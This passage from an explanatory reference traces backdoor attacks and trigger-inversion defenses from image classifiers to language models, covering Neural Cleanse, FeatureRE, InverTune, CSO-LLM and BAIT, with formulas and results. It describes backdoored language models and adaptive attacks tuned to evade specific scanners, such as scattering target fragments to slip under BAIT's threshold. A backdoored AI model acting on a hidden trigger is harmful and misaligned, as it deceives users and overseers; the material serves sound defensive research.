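# What the arms race over image-classifier backdoor defenses predicted about language model defenses

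## Backdoors, attackers and defenders

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine learning model. When an input contains a secret feature, called the trigger, the model does what an attacker chose in advance, and on other inputs it behaves normally. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. From 2018 on they published many defenses, and people who knew how a given defense worked repeatedly found ways around it. Language models, which produce text instead of a class, can also carry backdoors, and the main image defenses now have counterparts for them. This section defines the terms needed to judge whether the history of image defenses predicted that of language model defenses.

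A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network's answers fit a large set of examples. No one writes the network's rules by hand or can easily read them from the weights, so an extra rule can go unnoticed.

### The stop sign and the sticker

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They started with a network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added copies of stop-sign images to its training data, with a small sticker drawn on each sign, and labeled the copies as speed-limit signs. The sticker was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. After training, the network classified 90 to 94 percent of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker. Its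 average accuracy on clean images was 87 to 90 percent, compared with 90 percent for a network trained without the altered images. The researchers then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

Gu and colleagues assumed the victim was a user who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. This user holds back some labeled images and accepts the network only if it is accurate enough on them. None of those images contains the sticker, so the backdoored network passes. However, in the network whose backdoor used the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent, which a user checking each class separately might have noticed.

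They also tested what happens when a user adapts the downloaded network to a new task. The user kept the early layers, which detect visual features, and retrained the last layers from scratch on Swedish traffic signs. The adapted network scored 74.9 percent on clean Swedish signs and 61.6 percent on signs with stickers. A network adapted from an original without the backdoor scored 72.7 and 70.2 percent. The backdoor had weakened, but part of it survived retraining that the attacker did not control.

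### Measuring a backdoor

In the stop-sign case, the trigger is the sticker and the target behavior is the answer "speed limit". For a language model, the trigger might be a phrase in the prompt, and the target behavior might be a piece of text or an action. Three numbers describe how well a backdoor works and what it took to plant.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behavior appears. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as a conditional probability:

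Attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

Here x is a test image, y its true class, T the operation that adds the trigger, f the model and t the class that the attacker wants. The condition after the bar excludes images that already belong to the target class. But the formula in Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, includes all test images. With ten classes of equal size, a perfect classifier without a backdoor would score 10 percent on that formula and zero on the formula of Turner and colleagues. Small differences between published success rates can therefore come solely from which formula is used.

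Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants the backdoor to leave it unchanged, because a drop is the only sign of the attack that would show up in ordinary testing.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. CIFAR-10, a common test bed, has 50,000 small training images split evenly into ten classes. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent. The attack success rate was 99.9 percent on images with the trigger. Clean accuracy was 91.5 percent, compared with 92.0 percent for a network trained without poison.

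Some papers give the poisoning rate relative to a single class instead of the whole training set, which makes it look ten times larger on CIFAR-10. Turner and colleagues found that the BadNets attack already works very well with 75 poisoned images, which is 1.5 percent of one class and 0.15 percent of the training set.

### What the attacker controls

Attackers differ in how much of the process they can reach, and a defense that stops one may do nothing against another.

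The weakest attackers can alter only some of the training data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studied this case on face recognition, with triggers such as a pair of glasses. The attacker knew neither the design of the victim's model nor the rest of its training data. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 (less than 0.01 percent) gave an attack success rate above 90 percent, so one dishonest member of the data collection team could carry out the attack.

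The trainer hired by the user in *BadNets* has far more power, because they control the whole training run. They can poison as many examples as they like, change any setting, and rewrite the objective, the quantity that training minimizes, so that the network is rewarded for hiding the backdoor as well as for having one. Qi and colleagues point out that earlier attacks that disguised the backdoor inside the network relied on this power.

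An attacker can also edit the finished weights instead of tampering with training, which may leave no poisoned example for a defender to find. Abbasi and colleagues list tampered copies of published models and attacks on hardware, some of which need to flip only a single bit in memory. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), also includes control of the source code, for instance through a third-party library used in training.

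Whichever power the attacker uses to plant the rule, someone must still give the deployed model an input containing the trigger. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

The significance of a broken defense depends on how much control the attacker needed. If adding some data to the training set was enough, the result is bad news for nearly everyone. If the attack required control of the training run, the defense may still work for a developer who trains in-house on data gathered from strangers. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) argue in *Fine-Pruning* that researchers should assume a weak attacker when proposing an attack and a strong one when proposing a defense.

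Attackers who poison training data must also choose whether to give the poisoned examples false labels. In a dirty-label attack they do, as when the stop sign with a sticker is labeled as a speed limit sign. A person who looks at such an example can see that something is wrong. Turner and colleagues showed that finding these examples can take little effort. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each fitted its label. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 worst fits, and they were clearly mislabeled.

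In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example carries a label that a person would accept. Simply adding the trigger to correctly labeled images hardly works, because the network can learn to recognize a bird from its feathers and beak without using the trigger. Even when Turner and colleagues added the trigger to a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50 percent for only one of the ten classes. They then altered the images slightly to make the ordinary features harder for the network to learn, so that it relied on the trigger, while the images still looked right to a person. With 75 such images, the rate passed 50 percent for half of the classes. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks, describes similar backdoors for text, in which the poisoned training sentences do not contain the trigger words, so searching the data for the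 trigger finds nothing.

### What the defender holds

Defenders also differ in what they have access to. They may have the training data but no way of knowing which examples to distrust. With the weights, they can run the model, observe its internal activations and modify it. Some have a clean sample, a small set of examples they trust to be free of the trigger. Others have only query access, so they can send inputs and read outputs but nothing more.

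A company that trains its own model on scraped data can have everything on that list. Someone who downloads a finished model has the weights, and perhaps a sample of clean data, but never sees the poisoned training data. A customer of a hosted language model can usually only query it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that nearly 60 percent of the defenses start from a finished model, when any backdoor is already in place. They call access to a clean sample a standard assumption in this literature, and it is easy to overlook because it sounds modest.

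Most of the relevant defenses belong to four families. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input pattern that makes a suspect model show the target behavior. Neural Cleanse (2019) did this for image classifiers. Activation analysis, which includes activation clustering, compares the internal signals that training examples produce, on the assumption that poisoned and clean examples fall into separate groups. Pruning deletes neurons that are dormant, or nearly so, on clean inputs, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on them, and fine-pruning adds brief further training. Retraining continues the model's training on trusted examples, which is meant to make the backdoor fade. Researchers have since tested retraining on sleeper agents, which are language models trained to behave well until a trigger appears and harmfully afterwards.

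### Attackers who know the defense

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it will face. Such attacks had already broken many defenses in a neighboring field, the study of adversarial examples. These are inputs that an attacker alters slightly at the time of use so that an honestly trained model misclassifies them. Gu and colleagues liken adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model, whereas a backdoor is put there on purpose.

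Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images against attackers who knew nothing about the detector, attackers who knew what kind it was, and attackers who knew it completely. One method retrained the classifier to put adversarial images in a separate class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 percent of them when the attacker was unaware of it. When the attacker took it into account, the attack always succeeded, with only about 10 percent more distortion. Carlini and Wagner got past all ten methods, though some made the attack a little harder, mostly on simple images.

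A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradients, which an attacker uses to choose the next small change to try. The underlying weakness remained, and an attacker could exploit it by approximating the gradients. Six of the seven defenses failed completely and one failed partially. By 2020 the inventors of a defense normally tried adaptive attacks themselves, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen defenses tested this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that an adaptive attack has to be fitted to its defense by hand.

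This work gave grounds for suspicion about backdoor defenses. Turner and colleagues noted in 2019 that the existing methods offered no formal guarantees and that it was unclear whether they would withstand an adaptive attacker.

### What counts as a prediction

One field's record can predict another's in much the same way. When a defense fails on images, it is usually because the attacker violated one of its assumptions. Sometimes that assumption has nothing to do with images. Suppose a defender deletes dormant neurons, and an attacker makes the backdoor use active ones. The same attack would seem to work just as well in a network that processes text, so the failure on images predicts that deleting a language model's dormant neurons will not stop an attacker who expects it.

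The researchers who broke the image defenses made no formal forecasts of this kind. The claims are reconstructed after the fact, and the criteria for judging them are this reference's own. A claim is borne out if experiments on language models show the counterpart defense failing for the same reason, contradicted if a comparable test had the opposite result, and untested if nobody has run one. These criteria are deliberately strict in two ways. A language model defense that fails for an unrelated reason doesn't count as support for the claim. A defense that has survived only attackers who were unaware of it leaves the claim untested, because the detector with the 98.5 percent catch rate had survived such attackers too.

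Success rates and poisoning rates are harder to measure for language models than for image classifiers. Counting successful attacks on a classifier means comparing labels, but with a language model somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers often leave this judgment to another language model, and that many setups count any answer short of a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless. The poisoning rate is also harder to define, because a huge body of text has no clear boundaries between examples. Rando and colleagues list seven ways in which security problems have become harder to define, solve or evaluate with language models. Of the six research areas they compare, poisoning and backdoors is the only one to which all seven apply. A success rate of 90 percent on images may therefore not measure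 the same thing as 90 percent on text, so it is usually safer to compare why two defenses failed than how badly they failed.

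## Reconstructing triggers in image classifiers

Trigger inversion needs only a classifier's weights and some clean images. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced the first version that could tell a backdoored classifier from a clean one. The method also identified the attacker's target class and produced a working trigger. Many later inversion methods for images keep its basic design, and inventors of new attacks routinely test against it.

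### Looking for a shortcut

A sticker-like trigger works on almost any image. In a backdoored classifier, then, one small change moves nearly every picture into the attacker's class. Moving every picture into some other class should take a much bigger change, because the network has no shortcut to that class and the change has to overwrite much of what the picture shows. Wang and colleagues express this as two inequalities:

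δ(all → t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all → i), for every other class i

Here t is the target class, |T| is the size of the attacker's trigger, and δ(all → i) is the size of the smallest change that sends all images to class i. The first inequality holds for any trigger that works on every image, since the trigger is itself a change that sends all images to t. For the second, we assume that attackers prefer small triggers and that sending all images to a clean class takes a large change.

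The defender does not know t, so the search runs once for every class. Each run adjusts a pattern Δ, which gives a color for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the picture at that pixel. The blending formula is

x′(i,j,c) = (1 − m(i,j)) · x(i,j,c) + m(i,j) · Δ(i,j,c)

where i and j locate the pixel and c is the color channel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern covers it completely. A real sticker needs only those two values, but the values in between let the search improve the mask gradually by following gradients.

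For a candidate class y, the search then solves

minimize over m and Δ: ℓ(y, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|, for clean images x

A is the blending step and f is the classifier. The loss ℓ is large when the classifier's answer isn't y, and |m| is the sum of the values in the mask, so the second term penalizes large triggers. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99 percent of the clean images end up in class y. A classifier with 43 classes yields 43 masks, each about as small as the search could make it.

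### From mask sizes to a verdict

The last step is to decide whether any mask is suspiciously small. *Neural Cleanse* uses the median absolute deviation for this, because a single tiny mask affects a median much less than an average. The defender takes the median of all the mask sizes, measures how far each size is from it, and takes the median of those distances. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class's anomaly index is its mask's distance from the median size divided by this scaled deviation. *Neural Cleanse* marks a class as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

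The authors' *Neural Cleanse* code repository includes a backdoored traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes to practice on. The median mask size is 64.47, the deviation is 13.24, and the mask for class 33 has size 16.12:

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

The printed deviation already includes the factor of 1.4826; without that factor, it would be about 8.93. Any mask smaller than about 38 would have crossed the threshold, and only class 33's did. Scanning all 43 classes takes roughly ten minutes.

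### Results on six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers. They poisoned four themselves, following *BadNets*, with a white square covering about 1 percent of the image as the trigger. One of the four recognized handwritten digits, one recognized traffic signs, and two recognized faces, one of 65 people and the other of 1,283. The remaining two classifiers came from an earlier attack called Trojan Attack, whose trigger is designed to excite particular neurons. Both recognized the faces of 2,622 people, and their triggers covered 7 percent of the image. All six backdoored classifiers had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean counterparts stayed below 2.

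The method also flagged 23 classes that were not backdoor targets in the model with 1,283 faces, and one in a Trojan Attack model. Wang and colleagues explain that these classes are easier to reach than the rest. Chance may also have contributed, since a normal distribution would put about 29 of 1,283 classes more than two deviations below the median. But in the clean version of the same model, no class fell that far below the median.

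The reconstructed triggers worked on at least 97.5 percent of images, though they did not always match the attacker's. For digits, the search found a mask of size 12 in the same place as the real trigger of size 16. In one Trojan Attack model, the real trigger had size 3,481, and the search found one of size 311 in a different part of the image. Inversion searches for the smallest trigger that works, which is enough to detect a backdoor, but a repair based on that trigger can fail. Using the reconstructed trigger to choose which neurons to prune left one Trojan Attack backdoor largely intact.

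Retraining with the reconstructed trigger worked better. In most cases the authors took a tenth of the original training data, added the trigger to a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and trained for one pass. The attack success rate fell from above 97 percent to at most 6.7 percent in every model. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, on traffic signs. The same retraining on clean images alone left all four *BadNets* backdoors with success rates above 93 percent, so in those models the drop depended on the reconstructed trigger.

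Scan time grows with the number of classes. At 14.6 seconds per class, the face recognition model with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours, and a full scan of the largest models could take up to 17 days. Stopping most of the searches early cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

### The harder triggers its authors tried

Wang and colleagues also looked for triggers that would defeat their own method. It still worked against squares of randomly colored pixels but failed against large squares. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, detection failed once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14, about 19 percent of the image. The limit was 18 percent for digits and 39 percent for the model with 1,283 faces. With more classes, a clean class is generally harder to reach, so a larger trigger can still stand out.

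They then gave several classes their own triggers. With more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes infected, the anomaly index became unreliable. The search still recovered a correct trigger for every infected class, but so many masks were small that none looked unusual. A cautious defender could still retrain the model against the reconstructed triggers for all classes. When every class was infected, this cut the average attack success rate to 2.83 percent.

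When nine square triggers in different positions all led to the same class, each scan found only one of them, but after three rounds of scanning and retraining, every trigger worked less than 5 percent of the time. If a trigger affects only images from one class, the defender must search separately for each pair of original and target classes. This pairwise search caught such a backdoor in a digit classifier, but it multiplies the computation by the number of classes unless the defender finds a more efficient way to divide the work.

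All these variations still used a fixed patch of pixels. Attackers who set out to beat the method changed more than that.

### What the search takes for granted

*Neural Cleanse* works when the classifier has few enough classes to scan, only a few of them are targets, the trigger is small and the same on every image, and a mask and a pattern can express it. Only the last condition is about pixels, so a search for trigger phrases in a language model could depend just as much on the others.

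Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) made a more basic objection in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. They argue that the method actually searches for the smallest adversarial patch, a sticker that fools the classifier on any image whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. The method therefore relies on an unstated assumption that such patches are large in clean models and small in backdoored ones. The 23 innocent classes flagged in the face model fit this reading, since small universal patches apparently existed for them too. By the same argument, inversion cannot detect a semantic backdoor, whose trigger is a natural feature of the scene rather than something added to the image.

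**Size.** The original paper had already shown that a big enough square escapes detection. A blended trigger, which is a faint pattern laid over the whole image, is also large but much less conspicuous. An exact reconstruction of a pattern blended at 20 percent strength over a 32-by-32 image would have a mask size of 205, three times the median in the worked example. But blending doesn't guarantee escape, because the search may find a smaller pattern that sets off the same backdoor, as it did in the Trojan Attack models.

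*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) used a second network to produce a different trigger for each image, and trained the classifier to respond only to an image's own trigger. The attack succeeded 99.3 to 99.8 percent of the time on digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. With one image's trigger on another, the classifier still gave the correct class 88.2 to 96.8 percent of the time. *Neural Cleanse* did not flag these models. The attack undermines the first of the two inequalities because no single small change sends all images to the target class.

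*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warping of the whole image as its trigger. Warping moves existing pixels, so the new color at each point depends on the picture, and no fixed pattern can reproduce the change. The attack succeeded on 98.8 to 99.9 percent of images across four datasets. People asked to spot altered images were wrong 28 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 to 7.7 percent for four earlier attacks.

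But changing the kind of trigger was not enough to evade *Neural Cleanse*. When Nguyen and Tran trained on warped images in the usual way, the network learned pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warping itself, and *Neural Cleanse* detected the backdoor. They evaded detection only after also training on images with other, random warps and their correct labels, which forced the network to learn the exact warp. They altered about three in ten training images in total, and they assumed an attacker with full control of training. That assumption is strong, but it fits the case *Neural Cleanse* was meant for, in which a stranger supplies the finished model.

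An attacker who can only poison data has a harder time. In a 2023 study of such attackers, Abad and colleagues adapted four pretrained networks to CIFAR-10. With 2 percent of the data poisoned, WaNet succeeded at most 59 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for an ordinary patch. *Neural Cleanse* flagged the WaNet backdoor in two of the networks without identifying the right class, and missed it in the other two.

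*Neural Cleanse* also had trouble with the ordinary patch, missing it in one network and naming the wrong class in another. This is a much weaker record than six out of six, on the kind of trigger the method was built for. Part of the gap may come from how people run it, because the authors warn in their repository that incorrect settings have led to poor detection in several cases.

Style triggers go further than warping. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses an image-translating network to redraw the whole picture in a particular style, which serves as the trigger. Repeated rounds of training keep the classifier from relying on a simple cue, such as one color, and spread its response over many neurons. The trigger changes almost every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture, so it is neither small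 nor fixed.

**A few target classes.** *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) describes a backdoor that lets the attacker pick any target class at the moment of use. A trigger generator takes the image and the desired class and produces a faint pattern for that combination. With a poisoning rate of 10 percent, the attack succeeded 99.7 to 100 percent of the time on four datasets, one of which had 200 classes. At the same poisoning rate, giving each of those 200 classes its own patch succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time. *Neural Cleanse* gave every Marksman model an index below 2, because no class stands out when there is a shortcut to every class. *Neural Cleanse* had reported the same effect on a small scale, with nine or more infected traffic signs.

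Doan and colleagues trained the classifier and the generator together, so their attacker also controlled training. They then froze the generator and used its images to poison the training data of new classifiers, some with a different architecture. The attack still succeeded at least 99.1 percent of the time, so an attacker who already has a trained generator may only need to poison the data.

### Searching inside the network

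Defenders responded by changing where they searched. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues, a different group from the one that wrote *Neural Cleanse*, first measured how badly the older approach performed. They trained 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers for each of four attacks, along with 20 clean ones, and used them to compare four existing inversion methods (ABS, DeepInspect, TABOR and K-arm) with their own, FeatureRE.

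| Method | Patch found (of 20) | Style filter found (of 20) | WaNet found (of 20) | Input-dependent found (of 20) | Clean models wrongly flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 18 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepInspect | 20 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| K-arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 1 |

K-arm found every patch trigger but no style filters. TABOR flagged as many clean models as WaNet models, so its flags were not evidence of warping. The older methods had become good at finding patches, but this largely did not help them find other kinds of triggers.

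FeatureRE rests on an observation about the network's internal activations, or features. Pictures with the same kind of trigger can look very different as pixels, yet inside the network a certain group of features takes nearly the same values on all of them. Wang, Mei and colleagues describe these features as orthogonal to the ordinary ones: changing what the picture shows leaves the trigger's signal alone. They cut the network at its last convolutional layer into a first part A, which turns an image into features, and a second part B, which turns features into a class. The search then solves

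minimize over F and m: ℓ(B((1 − m) · a + m · v), y)

Here a holds the features of a clean image, m now selects features instead of pixels, and v holds the values that the selected features take when the trigger is present. F is a small neural network that transforms whole images, so it can imitate a warp or a change of style. The values in v are averages over the images F produces. Three limits keep the search from finding nonsense: F may change an image only a little, the selected features must vary little across transformed images, and m may cover only a small share of the features, 5 percent by default.

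FeatureRE reports a backdoor whenever the reconstructed feature pattern sends more than 80 percent of images to the candidate class, so the verdict no longer depends on comparing classes. That should help against a model with many target classes, and the method found nine of ten backdoors that shifted every class to the next one. Using ten clean images per class, it judged 93 percent of models correctly on average. Reversing the sign of the selected features then reduced the average attack success rate from 96.8 to 0.3 percent, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

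The method depends on new assumptions: that the trigger's features are separate from the ordinary ones, that they are few in number, and that the triggered image stays close to the original. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested the first assumption themselves, with an attack that penalizes the network for keeping the two kinds of features separate. Detection accuracy fell from 98 to 65 percent, where guessing would give 50. The attack's success rate also fell, from nearly 100 percent to 93.7, and clean accuracy dropped from 94.3 to 87.4 percent. They argue that a successful backdoor must produce the separation, but their experiment supports only the weaker claim that one way of avoiding it makes the attack less successful and lowers clean accuracy. Their tests also used a simple style filter, and a style backdoor spread over more neurons might exceed the 5 percent limit.

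### When nobody can list the classes

CLIP and similar models place images and text in a shared space, where a picture of a dog is close to the words "a photo of a dog". Users can sort images into any categories they can describe in words, so there is no fixed list of classes to scan one by one.

*InverTune* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) identifies the attacker's target class first and then reconstructs the trigger. It computes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, into any wrong class. In a backdoored model, the easiest errors to cause are those toward the attacker's target, so the defender picks the class whose share of predictions rises most when the perturbation is added. In a model with the target "mushroom", the share of images classified as "mushroom" rose by 97 percentage points. The next largest gain was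 two points, for "agaric", which is also a mushroom.

The second stage reuses the blending formula and mask-size penalty of *Neural Cleanse*. The search moves the altered image toward the target's text in the shared space, while further terms keep the image and its representation close to the original. Finally, the defender retrains only the neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. Against BadCLIP, an attack designed for these models, the success rate fell from 98.4 to 0.5 percent and clean accuracy from 58.3 to 55.3 percent.

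The reconstruction mattered, because when Sun and colleagues retrained with the adversarial perturbation instead of the reconstructed trigger, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 54.3 percent of the time. The perturbation revealed the target but was a poor substitute for the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov were right that searching for a trigger means searching for an adversarial patch, but adversarial changes evidently differ in how much of the backdoor they expose.

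Surprisingly, the fixed mask and pattern also worked against WaNet, whose success rate fell from 96.2 to 0.1 percent. This doesn't quite overturn the earlier result. Sun and colleagues don't mention training on random warps when they describe their WaNet attack, so they may have tested the easier version, which *Neural Cleanse* could also catch.

InverTune assumes that the backdoor creates one dominant direction in which the model errs. A Marksman-style backdoor, which has a shortcut to every answer, would in principle give the perturbation no single answer to favor. Sun and colleagues did test two attackers who knew the method and trained against its reconstruction stage. The more aggressive one reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 63.5 percent, but the defense still identified the target. The final attack success rate was close to zero for both attackers.

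The defender must also name the target at least approximately. When the target was "mushroom", the repair worked almost as well with "agaric", but with "bee" the attack still succeeded 78.9 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues draw their candidates from a standard list of 1,000 object names, and argue that a target missing from the list will usually have a close relative on it. That is plausible for objects in photographs, but a language model's target behavior can be any text or action, and nobody has a 1,000-entry list that comes close to covering those.

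## Reconstructing triggers in language models

Trigger inversion on text faces another obstacle besides the missing list of targets. The image search can follow a gradient step by step because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. A language model's input is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The search can use a gradient to improve an embedding, but the result usually doesn't match any token, so it corresponds to no text that an attacker could type.

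There are also far too many possible token sequences to try them all. LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and some newer models have 256,000. With 32,000 tokens, a seven-token target has 32,000⁷ candidates, or about 3 × 10³¹ (*BAIT*; Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). *BAIT* tested searching for the trigger and the target together, favoring triggers that made the model give the same answer to many different prompts. Four search methods ran for 1,000 steps on a model with a known backdoor. All four stalled at a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

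Mask size has no obvious counterpart in text either. Image scanners treat a model as backdoored if they find what *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) calls an "exceptionally small trigger". The closest equivalent in text is a short phrase, but finding one that changes the output doesn't prove that a model is backdoored. Adding the ordinary word "magnificent" to a negative review may be enough to make a clean classifier label it positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had made the same objection to image scanners.

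### Searching for words in text classifiers

Early adaptations worked on text classifiers, which still have a short list of classes, so they only had to deal with the tokens. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) replaced the step that turns words into tokens, which blocks gradients, with an equivalent calculation that lets them through. Its search estimates how likely each word is to be part of the trigger, and a second test checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to the most likely words.

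DBS, the method in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022), starts with a blend of all tokens at each position of the trigger. The weight of token i in the blend is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

where the search adjusts the scores s, and τ is a setting called the temperature. At a high temperature many tokens share the weight. As the temperature falls, one token comes to dominate, so the blend gradually turns into real text. When the search gets stuck on a poor trigger, DBS raises the temperature again to get it moving.

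Neither method deals fully with words like "magnificent". Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, showed how much such words get in the way. They planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." in a classifier of film reviews, with "positive" as the target class, and ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews toward "positive". The top of the list had words like "effective" and "adept", and "seriously" came 830th. They then changed the score to

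J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

where z is a candidate trigger and low scores are suspicious. M is the average probability of the correct class minus that of the target class once z is in the text. C measures whether z moves the model's activations in the direction of genuine examples of the target class. A word that works because it is positive gets a penalty, and a word that works for no visible reason does not. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place.

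Li and colleagues tested two versions of the method. One builds triggers from real tokens, while the other searches among embeddings and only detects backdoors. The table gives results for the trigger "Tell me seriously." when the poisoned examples had false labels, at the higher of two poisoning rates. A detection counted only if the method also identified the right target class.

| Method | Seven topics: backdoored models found (of 10) | Seven topics: clean models flagged (of 10) | Film sentiment: backdoored models found (of 10) | Film sentiment: clean models flagged (of 10) |
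|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| CSO-LLM, embeddings | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Real tokens, no penalty | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| DBS | 5 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| PICCOLO | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

DBS flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones. PICCOLO raised no false alarms but missed every backdoor in the seven-topic classifiers. *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (2024) had already described methods of this type as sensitive to the model's architecture and to the task. On the seven-topic classifiers, CSO-LLM also recovered 55 of 60 trigger tokens across both labeling methods, while DBS recovered one and PICCOLO recovered three. But CSO-LLM's real-token version takes about 23 hours for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and its embedding version takes 20 minutes.

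An attacker can also exploit the penalty. When Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger, both versions missed all ten models. The drawback for the attacker was that other positive words also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for "Tell me seriously." A filter that removes improbable words from the input also caught the trigger.

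All these tests used language models as classifiers with one-token answers. Li and colleagues describe free-form text as a much more ambitious goal for future work.

### Searching for the target

In free-form text, the target may be easier to find than the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If many poisoned examples end in the same sentence, the model learns that the trigger leads to that sentence and that each word in it leads to the next. A defender who supplies the first word may then get the rest without knowing the trigger. BAIT uses this observation.

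Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for the effect:

Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε) · (1−β^(1/m)) / (|V|−1) ]

Q(t) is the average probability of the target's t-th token given the earlier ones, whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. ε is the poisoning rate, m is the target's length and |V| is the vocabulary size. The model gives the full target on poisoned training prompts with probability α, and the correct answer on clean ones with probability β. With a large vocabulary, the last term is tiny, so ε nearly cancels and the lower bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). For α = 0.8 and a ten-token target, the bound for the final token is 0.78, even with a poisoning rate of 1 percent. The derivation assumes that the trigger and target never occur in clean training data. When they do, Q(t) can fall below the bound.

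BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the target. It appends the token to each of 20 clean prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token, and follows the most likely continuation for up to 20 tokens. It drops the candidate if the predictions are too spread out, and looks one step ahead if they are moderately uncertain. In one model the target began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", "are" had a higher average probability (0.26) than "have" (0.17). BAIT chose "have" after looking ahead, because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with probability 0.99, while no token followed "We are" with probability above 0.17. BAIT classifies a model as backdoored if the average probability along its best sequence, called the Q-score, is above 0.9.

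BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 122 open models. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Five trigger-search methods adapted to the same task, including DBS, averaged about 0.61. BAIT needs only output probabilities. It also flagged three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, and it recovered two of the three targets exactly.

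Shen and colleagues then attacked their own method by scattering pieces of the target through clean answers, which teaches the model that those words don't have to follow one another. With 20 percent of the data poisoned and another 20 percent altered this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, and the attack still succeeded 91 percent of the time. The model's score on clean prompts fell by a third. A clean model in the same experiment had a Q-score of 0.35, so a lower threshold would have caught the attack.

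Using 20 paraphrases of the target lowered the Q-score further, to 0.53, but at that poisoning rate the attack worked only half the time. Doubling the rate to 20 percent made it work 91 percent of the time and brought the Q-score back up to 0.94. The larger limitation is that the target must be roughly the same text every time, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code produces different code for each request.

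### Planted examples and trained self-reports

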